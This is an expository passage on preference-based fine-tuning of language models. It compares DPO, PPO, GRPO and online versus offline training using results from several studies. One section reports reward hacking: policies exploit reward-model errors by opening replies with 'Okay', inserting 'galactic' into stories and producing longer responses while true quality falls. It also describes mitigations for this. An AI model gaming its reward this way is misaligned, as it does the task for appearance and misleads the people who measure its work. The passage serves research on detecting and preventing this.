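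Their results also challenge part of Swamy and colleagues' explanation. Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-1B to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Such a route is easy to check but thought to be hard to find. The implicit reward was correct on 99.3 per cent of new pairs, compared with 98.0 per cent for the explicit reward, even though the model that supplied the implicit reward could not produce a single correct route.

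DPO can learn to rank correct answers above incorrect ones while still rarely generating correct answers, because its implicit reward measures changes in probability. Razin and colleagues prove that this reward can place every correct answer ahead of every incorrect one by a margin δ while the total probability of correct answers grows by no more than a factor of exp(δ/β). If that probability starts at one in a billion and δ/β is 3, it can end up no higher than about 20 in a billion.

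This refutes the claim that an implicit reward model must learn to produce good answers before it can recognise them, but not the claim that a separate reward model needs less data, because the Hamiltonian experiment did not compare how much data each kind of reward model needed. Razin and colleagues accept that a generation–verification gap may still explain why RLHF produces better *policies* than DPO. The two-word summaries are some evidence against their own account, because exact wording should matter at least as much there, yet the reward model hardly helped.

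### From labelled rejections to responses nobody labelled

Like basic unlikelihood training, DPO directly adjusts the probabilities of only the text in its dataset. But when generating text, a language model continues from its own earlier words, including its mistakes, and a fixed dataset may not include those mistakes. A reward model can score anything the policy writes, so it can provide feedback on them.

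That feedback is only as good as the reward model's guesses about unlabelled text. The Bradley–Terry loss never corrects those guesses. At RLHF's optimum, a change in the reward function r affects the policy's log probability through

$$\nabla_r\log\pi(y\mid x)=\frac1\beta\Big(\nabla_r\,r(x,y)-\mathbb E_{y'\sim\pi}\big[\nabla_r\,r(x,y')\big]\Big).$$

The last term averages over the policy's responses, so it could adjust their rewards during training. But like Z(x) in the derivation of DPO, it cancels within each pair, so neither DPO nor ordinary reward-model training checks the reward on the policy's current responses. On this view, collecting new human labels on those responses matters more than choosing between the two methods.

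The formula for explicit rewards shows how the rejected response contributes. In the earlier example about why the sky is blue, suppose the hidden state consists of two numbers, one for talk of scattering and one for talk of reflection. The chosen response is at (1, 0), and the rejected one, about the ocean, is at (0, 1). The policy then writes two unlabelled answers. One says that short wavelengths are deflected and is at (0.9, 0.1), while the other says that the sky mirrors lakes and is at (0.1, 0.9). A training step on the labelled pair changes their scores in proportion to +0.8 and −0.8. Without the rejected response, the changes would be proportional to +0.9 and +0.1, so the lake answer's score would rise instead of falling.

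The low score of the lake answer therefore comes from the rejected response. A reward model generalizes from a labelled rejection to similar responses, so its benefit depends at least partly on the negative examples. Lowering the probability of the labelled rejected responses cannot replace the reward model, because the policy's next mistake may be worded differently.

An experiment by Swamy and colleagues supports this reading. When the labelled pairs were sampled from the SFT model, a round of training on more samples from that model, scored by a reward model, did about as well as DPO on the labelled pairs. The reward model added little when the responses it scored were much like those already labelled, but it helped when it scored new responses from a policy that DPO had already changed.

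A reward model can also convey this information without any negative gradient in the policy. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) used the same summarisation task with Pythia-1B, and an AI judge compared the results with human-written summaries. The SFT model won 25.6 per cent of the comparisons. Using a reward model to pick the best of 64 samples raised the win rate to 32.0 per cent without changing the policy's parameters. PPO with the same reward model and a KL penalty reached 40.2 per cent, and DPO reached 38.8 per cent.

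### When the policy exploits the reward model's errors

The ability to score any response is also a weakness. A reward model will give some bad responses high scores, and policy training can then reinforce those responses, a problem known as reward hacking. When Xu and colleagues removed the KL penalty from PPO, the win rate fell from 40.2 to 7.2 per cent. The same reward model, trained on the same rejected responses, had raised the win rate about 15 points above the SFT model's with the penalty and lowered it 18 points below without it.

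Their remedy was to make the reward model pessimistic. After ordinary training, they adjusted it by minimising

$$\mathbb E\big[r(x,y_{\text{best}})\big]-\mathbb E\big[r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big]+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{pairs}},$$

where y_best is the highest-scoring of 64 samples, y_ref is a response from the reference model, and the last term is the Bradley–Terry loss on the human pairs, with λ at 10. The first two terms lower the scores of the responses that the reward model likes best, unless the human pairs support those scores. High-scoring samples thus serve as negative examples although no person has judged them.

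PPO without a KL penalty then won 40.8 per cent of comparisons, although the policy had moved more than ten times as far from the reference model as in the ordinary run with a penalty. Picking the best of 64 samples with the pessimistic reward model won 39.2 per cent, again without changing the policy. The best-of-N result rose and fell by up to 2.6 points as N changed, so differences of a point or two between these methods mean little. The recovery from 7.2 per cent is much too large to be explained by such noise.

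Larger and newer models have the same problem. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 200 steps with a variant of GRPO. The two tasks were acting as a counsellor, with a reward model based on clinical psychologists' preferences, and writing short stories, with a reward model based on readers' preferences. Separate benchmarks, MindEval for counselling and EQ-Bench for creative writing, measured quality during training.

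In both tasks, the reward model's score kept rising while quality peaked and then fell. The MindEval score fell from 3.69 at its peak to 3.37 at the end, and the EQ-Bench score from 58.9 to 54.8. About half of the decline in counselling came from one of MindEval's five categories, which covers communication problems typical of AI. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 per cent. Nearly all the stories eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

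These failures show a limit of preference pairs as well as of reward models. A person comparing two replies has no reason to reject one for opening with "Okay". The opening becomes a fault only when it is repeated across hundreds of replies, which a comparison of two replies cannot show. Better labels of the same kind may therefore not be enough. Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model on the behaviours they had discovered, and the policy still exploited it.

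They had more success with explicit prohibitions. Every five training steps, they used another language model to find suspicious habits in the responses being reinforced and write a penalty for each one. A judge model then checked every new response, and each fault it found lowered the reward by 0.5. The final scores were 3.80 on MindEval and 60.5 on EQ-Bench, both higher than the best scores from runs that used the reward model alone. The penalties resemble the named faults that Cheng recommends in place of comparisons, but here they corrected a preference reward model, which still supplied the main measure of quality.

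## What do policy gradients and fresh samples add?

Besides its reward model, PPO differs from ordinary DPO in two ways. It trains on responses the policy has just generated, and it updates the policy with a policy gradient instead of a contrastive loss. Most comparisons of PPO with DPO change both at once, so when PPO scores better, it is unclear which difference helped.

Online DPO uses fresh samples but no policy gradient. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a loop in which the current policy writes several responses to a prompt and a reward model scores them. Each step then trains the policy with the DPO loss, using the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. If the same reward model also labels the pairs for offline DPO, any advantage of online DPO must come from the fresh samples. Any remaining gap between online DPO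 and PPO or GRPO must come from the update rule.

### How much the update rules differ

On a single pair of fresh samples, DPO and two-sample REINFORCE move the parameters in the same direction, as shown earlier. DPO's weight w generally varies from pair to pair, but it is always one half if training replaces the reference model with the current policy before every step.

For questions with right and wrong answers, the comparison extends to whole groups of samples. Let p be the probability that the policy answers a question correctly. By the baseline identity, the average difference between the gradient for a right answer and the gradient for a wrong one is

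$$\mathbb E\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\mid\text{right}\big]-\mathbb E\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\mid\text{wrong}\big]=\frac{\nabla_\theta\,p}{p(1-p)}=\nabla_\theta\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Online DPO with a constant w therefore increases the log odds of a correct answer, while a plain policy gradient increases the probability itself. The expected directions are the same on any one question, but the methods weight questions differently. If the policy gets one question right 10 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent of the time, then with eight samples per question the first has 36 per cent as much influence as the second under the policy gradient. Under online DPO it has about 57 per cent as much, even though online DPO skips a question whenever all eight answers are wrong.

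The methods differ more when a reward model supplies the scores and the reference model stays frozen. In the earlier example, four answers about the sky scored 2.1, 1.4, −0.6 and −0.9. A policy gradient weights each of the four answers by its advantage. Online DPO uses only the best and worst answers, ignores how far apart they scored, and reduces the update as the policy comes to favour the best one.

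### PPO against DPO in 2024

In early 2024, DPO and similar methods often had the best results on academic benchmarks, while the makers of ChatGPT and Claude used PPO. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) compared DPO and PPO on dialogue, safety and programming. It also tested iterative DPO, which generates new responses with the latest policy in each round and labels them with a reward model or, for code, with test cases.

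The table shows their main results. The dialogue score comes from a separate reward model, and the helpfulness score is relative to an existing safety-trained model. The dialogue and safety tests used Llama 2 7B, and the coding tests used Code Llama 34B. The APPS column gives the percentage of introductory problems solved within five attempts. For CodeContests, each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten.

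| Training | Dialogue score | Safe responses, % | Helpfulness | APPS, % | CodeContests, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 52.1 | −2.12 | 38.6 | 15.2 |
| DPO | 0.611 | 95.8 | −2.86 | – | 0.0 |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 99.9 | −2.96 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
| PPO | 0.718 | 99.5 | 1.69 | 44.4 | 22.4 |

In dialogue, iterative DPO closed 63 per cent of the gap between DPO and PPO. It also matched PPO on safety, but its responses were much less helpful. In programming, iterative DPO did worse than SFT, while PPO did much better.

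The programming results are weaker evidence for policy gradients than they look, because the training responses differed as well as the update rule. On APPS, the base model often failed to write a single correct program in five tries. In those cases, Xu and colleagues used a correct program from the dataset as the chosen response, so many pairs compared the model's own failed program with a correct one written by someone else. PPO trained only on programs generated by the model it was training.

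PPO's results also depended heavily on its settings. With small batches and no normalisation of advantages, it solved 18.0 per cent of the introductory APPS problems, less than half SFT's score. Normalising the advantages raised this to 38.1 per cent, larger batches to 42.3, and a slowly updated reference model to 44.4. The best and worst versions of PPO differed by 26.4 percentage points, more than twice PPO's final lead over iterative DPO.

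A toy experiment in the same study, with eight prompts and eight possible responses to each, suggests another benefit of fresh samples. The preference pairs covered only some of the responses. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO's reward model also overrated some uncovered responses, but PPO kept their probabilities low, probably because its KL penalty, unlike DPO's loss, applies to responses outside the data.

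### How the ranking changes with model size

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison et al., 2024) examines preference data, training procedure and loss function separately. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) points out that this study and the one by Xu and colleagues each compared only a few methods, and reports a larger study with about 240 training runs in a single code base.

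Li trained Qwen2.5 instruct models of four sizes on GSM8K's 7,473 school math problems. SFT used the dataset's solutions, and the preference methods used pairs the models generated beforehand. IPO is a variant of DPO with a squared loss, and SimPO drops the reference model and averages log probabilities over tokens. The policy-gradient methods were three versions of GRPO, with four samples per question and no KL penalty. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

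| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| GRPO, token-level | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |
| GRPO, GSPO version | 19.9 | 39.6 | – | – |
| GRPO, CISPO version | 0.2 | 5.2 | – | – |

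At 0.5B, token-level GRPO did slightly worse than DPO and took 46 times as long to train. At 1.5B it was the best method, 3.6 points above SFT and 8.9 above DPO. Li suggests that the larger model wrote enough correct solutions to learn from. The study has no GRPO results at 3B or 7B, so it cannot show whether the advantage holds at those sizes.

The ranking of the offline methods reversed between 1.5B and 7B. SFT went from best to worst, and SimPO went from worst to best. SFT beat DPO by five points at 1.5B but trailed it by seven at 7B. Many of the experiments on negative examples used one model size, and this result is a reason to doubt that their rankings hold at others.

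Part of the reversal comes from the format of the answers, because these scores count an answer only if it appears in the expected form. Li also reports a more lenient score that accepts the right number in other forms. On that score, the 7B results are 85.0 for DPO, 83.1 for IPO, 82.5 for KTO, 81.0 for SimPO and 80.3 for SFT. SimPO drops from first to fourth, although SFT remains last. On the lenient score, the 3B model falls from 62.9 before training to between 40 and 45 after SFT, DPO or SimPO, so training that appeared to help made it worse at getting the right number.

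The number of independent runs is also small. A bug initially made runs with different random seeds use the data in the same order. Li fixed this and retrained the offline methods at 1.5B with three seeds each, and some of the 3B models with one or two. The 7B comparison effectively has one run per method.

At 1.5B parameters, Li also compared DPO with 19 variants of its loss, running each with five seeds. Making 19 comparisons raises the odds that some variant will beat DPO by chance, so Li used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5 per cent significance threshold by 19. No variant beat DPO at that threshold, and SimPO was significantly worse.

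This is weak evidence that the loss doesn't matter. ORPO, which combines a preference term with SFT, averaged 4.1 points more than DPO (53.9 per cent against 49.8) and still missed the corrected threshold. That is hard to reconcile with Li's claim that five seeds are enough to detect differences of one point. Twelve of the 20 versions also ended with exactly the same training loss for every seed, apparently because of the software fault, even though their reported accuracies varied.

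One of the 20 versions, labelled online DPO, scored 48.4 per cent, but that score probably doesn't measure the effect of fresh samples, because training seems to have been too short to generate any. Each version trained for 14 to 27 minutes on one GPU, whereas the GRPO runs, which did generate text, took about 84 minutes on two GPUs.

Li estimates that online training adds about nine points over offline training, based on the gap between GRPO and DPO at 1.5B. That gap includes the effects of both the update rule and the samples. It also depends on the task, because on the harder MATH problems, SFT, DPO, KTO, SimPO and token-level GRPO finished within 0.54 points of each other at this size. Fresh samples are clearly not enough if the update rule is unstable, since all three versions of GRPO used them and their scores at 1.5B ranged from 5.2 to 58.0 per cent.

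### Rufus-Air and the choice against DPO

Amazon's open recipe for a 106-billion-parameter model uses policy gradients in its final stage. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained the base version of GLM-4.5-Air with SFT and six stages of reinforcement learning on skills such as mathematics, coding and web search. For the final RLHF stage, they chose GRPO with an open 8-billion-parameter reward model over DPO so that the reward would act on the policy's own responses rather than a fixed dataset, but they report no DPO run at this stage to test the choice.

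The prompts came from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences, but training did not use the dataset's chosen and rejected responses. Those responses averaged fewer than 80 tokens, and the reward model gave both kinds negative scores on average. DPO would have trained the policy directly on these responses.

The final stage raised the model's win rate on Arena-Hard v2 from 83.1 to 89.1 per cent on hard prompts and from 38.6 to 53.0 per cent on creative writing. An AI judge compares responses in this benchmark. The other benchmarks tracked during the run moved by at most 1.3 points. GLM-4.5-Air's official release still scored higher on creative writing, at 60.3 per cent.

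Chang and colleagues also describe three problems with training prompts. Training on the unfiltered HH-RLHF prompts damaged coding and instruction following, so before training they removed prompts whose stored responses were missing or degenerate. With prompts from HelpSteer3, another preference dataset, the reward rose slowly, and scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Prompts that required tool use or complex instructions were unsuitable because the reward model could not judge the results reliably.

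HelpSteer3 had the widest average score gap between chosen and rejected responses, which might have made it a good dataset for DPO. With fresh samples, the stored responses matter much less than the reward model's ability to judge new responses to the same prompts. Chang and colleagues put RLHF last because a learned reward is easy to exploit, and they reduced the scores of overlong responses.

### The same pairs in a different order

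Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, isolated the effect of fresh samples by keeping the loss the same. They used IPO, which pulls the difference between the two log ratios towards a fixed target m:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{IPO}}=\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}-m\Big)^2.$$

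An 11-billion-parameter model labelled the pairs in four public preference datasets, in place of human judges. Offline training applied the loss to those pairs. Online training first fitted a smaller preference model to them, then used it to label new pairs from the current policy. The policies had 770 million parameters.

At the same KL divergence from the SFT model, the online policies generally won more comparisons, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. The margin was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for harmlessness and general chat. Tang and colleagues tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training, so poor tuning of the offline runs probably doesn't explain the gap.

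They then saved every labeled pair from an online run and used these pairs for offline training. Training in the original order repeats the online run exactly, and a small amount of shuffling did no harm. In random order, training did little better than ordinary offline training on three of the four datasets and came much closer to online training on the fourth, general chat. The pairs, labels and loss were the same, so most of the benefit of online training on those three datasets depended on using each pair when the policy was likely to generate such responses.

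Training offline on better responses helped only slightly. Tang and colleagues trained the SFT model on new pairs generated by the finished online policy, which wrote much better responses. The gain was small, likely because both responses in such a pair were rare under the SFT model, so learning to prefer one over the other had little effect on what it normally wrote. Offline training worked better when the responses came from a model close to the one being trained.

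The online policies wrote better responses than the offline ones, even though their implicit rewards' accuracy on the original pairs stayed slightly below 50 per cent, compared with 60 to 70 per cent for the offline policies. A policy can therefore improve without learning to favour the dataset's chosen responses over its rejected ones, and learning to favour them does not guarantee better writing.

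*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that offline methods might catch up with online ones if they avoided DPO's specific faults. That remains possible, but Tang and colleagues found that offline training also lagged with IPO and with a loss closer to SFT, and that larger policies did not close the gap.

### The same reward with two update rules

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared offline, semi-online and online DPO with GRPO on a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A reward model scored chat responses to 1,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, and an automatic check supplied the reward for mathematics. Offline DPO trained on responses from the starting model, while online DPO and GRPO trained on responses from the current policy at every step. Semi-online DPO generated responses with a copy of the policy that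 was updated only every ten steps.

The table gives scores on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, and on MATH500.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 27.8 | 47.4 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.2 | 53.7 |
| Semi-online DPO | 81.6 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 50.4 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 54.3 | 58.1 |

Offline DPO achieved 46 per cent of online DPO's gain on each chat benchmark and 56 per cent on MATH500. Both used the same loss and source of rewards, so the rest of the gain came from refreshing the samples. Semi-online DPO kept most of the gain from refreshing on AlpacaEval 2 and MATH500, but only about 40 per cent of it on Arena-Hard.

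Replacing online DPO with GRPO had no consistent effect. GRPO scored 7.9 points lower on AlpacaEval 2, 3.9 higher on Arena-Hard and 0.6 lower on MATH500. Both chat benchmark differences exceed the reported evaluation error, but that error does not include variation between training runs.

The near tie in mathematics is unsurprising because the two methods were almost the same in those experiments. Lanchantin and colleagues updated online DPO's reference model along with the policy, which keeps w at one half. For GRPO, they used each batch for a single update and did not divide by response length. The probability ratio is then 1 when the gradient is computed, so clipping has no effect and GRPO reduces to REINFORCE with the group average as its baseline, plus a small KL penalty. Pairing every right answer with every wrong one in DPO, or adding the GRPO loss to the DPO loss, did not substantially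 change the results.

The chat runs are a better test of the update rule because online DPO kept its original reference model. But their gains partly reflect the reward model's bias towards long responses, as responses grew longer during online training. Lanchantin and colleagues allowed for length when choosing which version of each model to test, and the benchmarks also correct for it. Online DPO on chat improved preference results but lowered MATH500 accuracy from 47.4 to 35.0 per cent.

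For this model, fresh samples account for roughly half of the improvement from online DPO, and the policy-gradient update adds nothing consistent beyond that. The programming results from 2024 are the main evidence that PPO's update can do much better, but those experiments trained the two methods on different responses. The gain from fresh samples also cannot be credited to positive or negative examples alone, because each new pair contains one response to favour and one to avoid.
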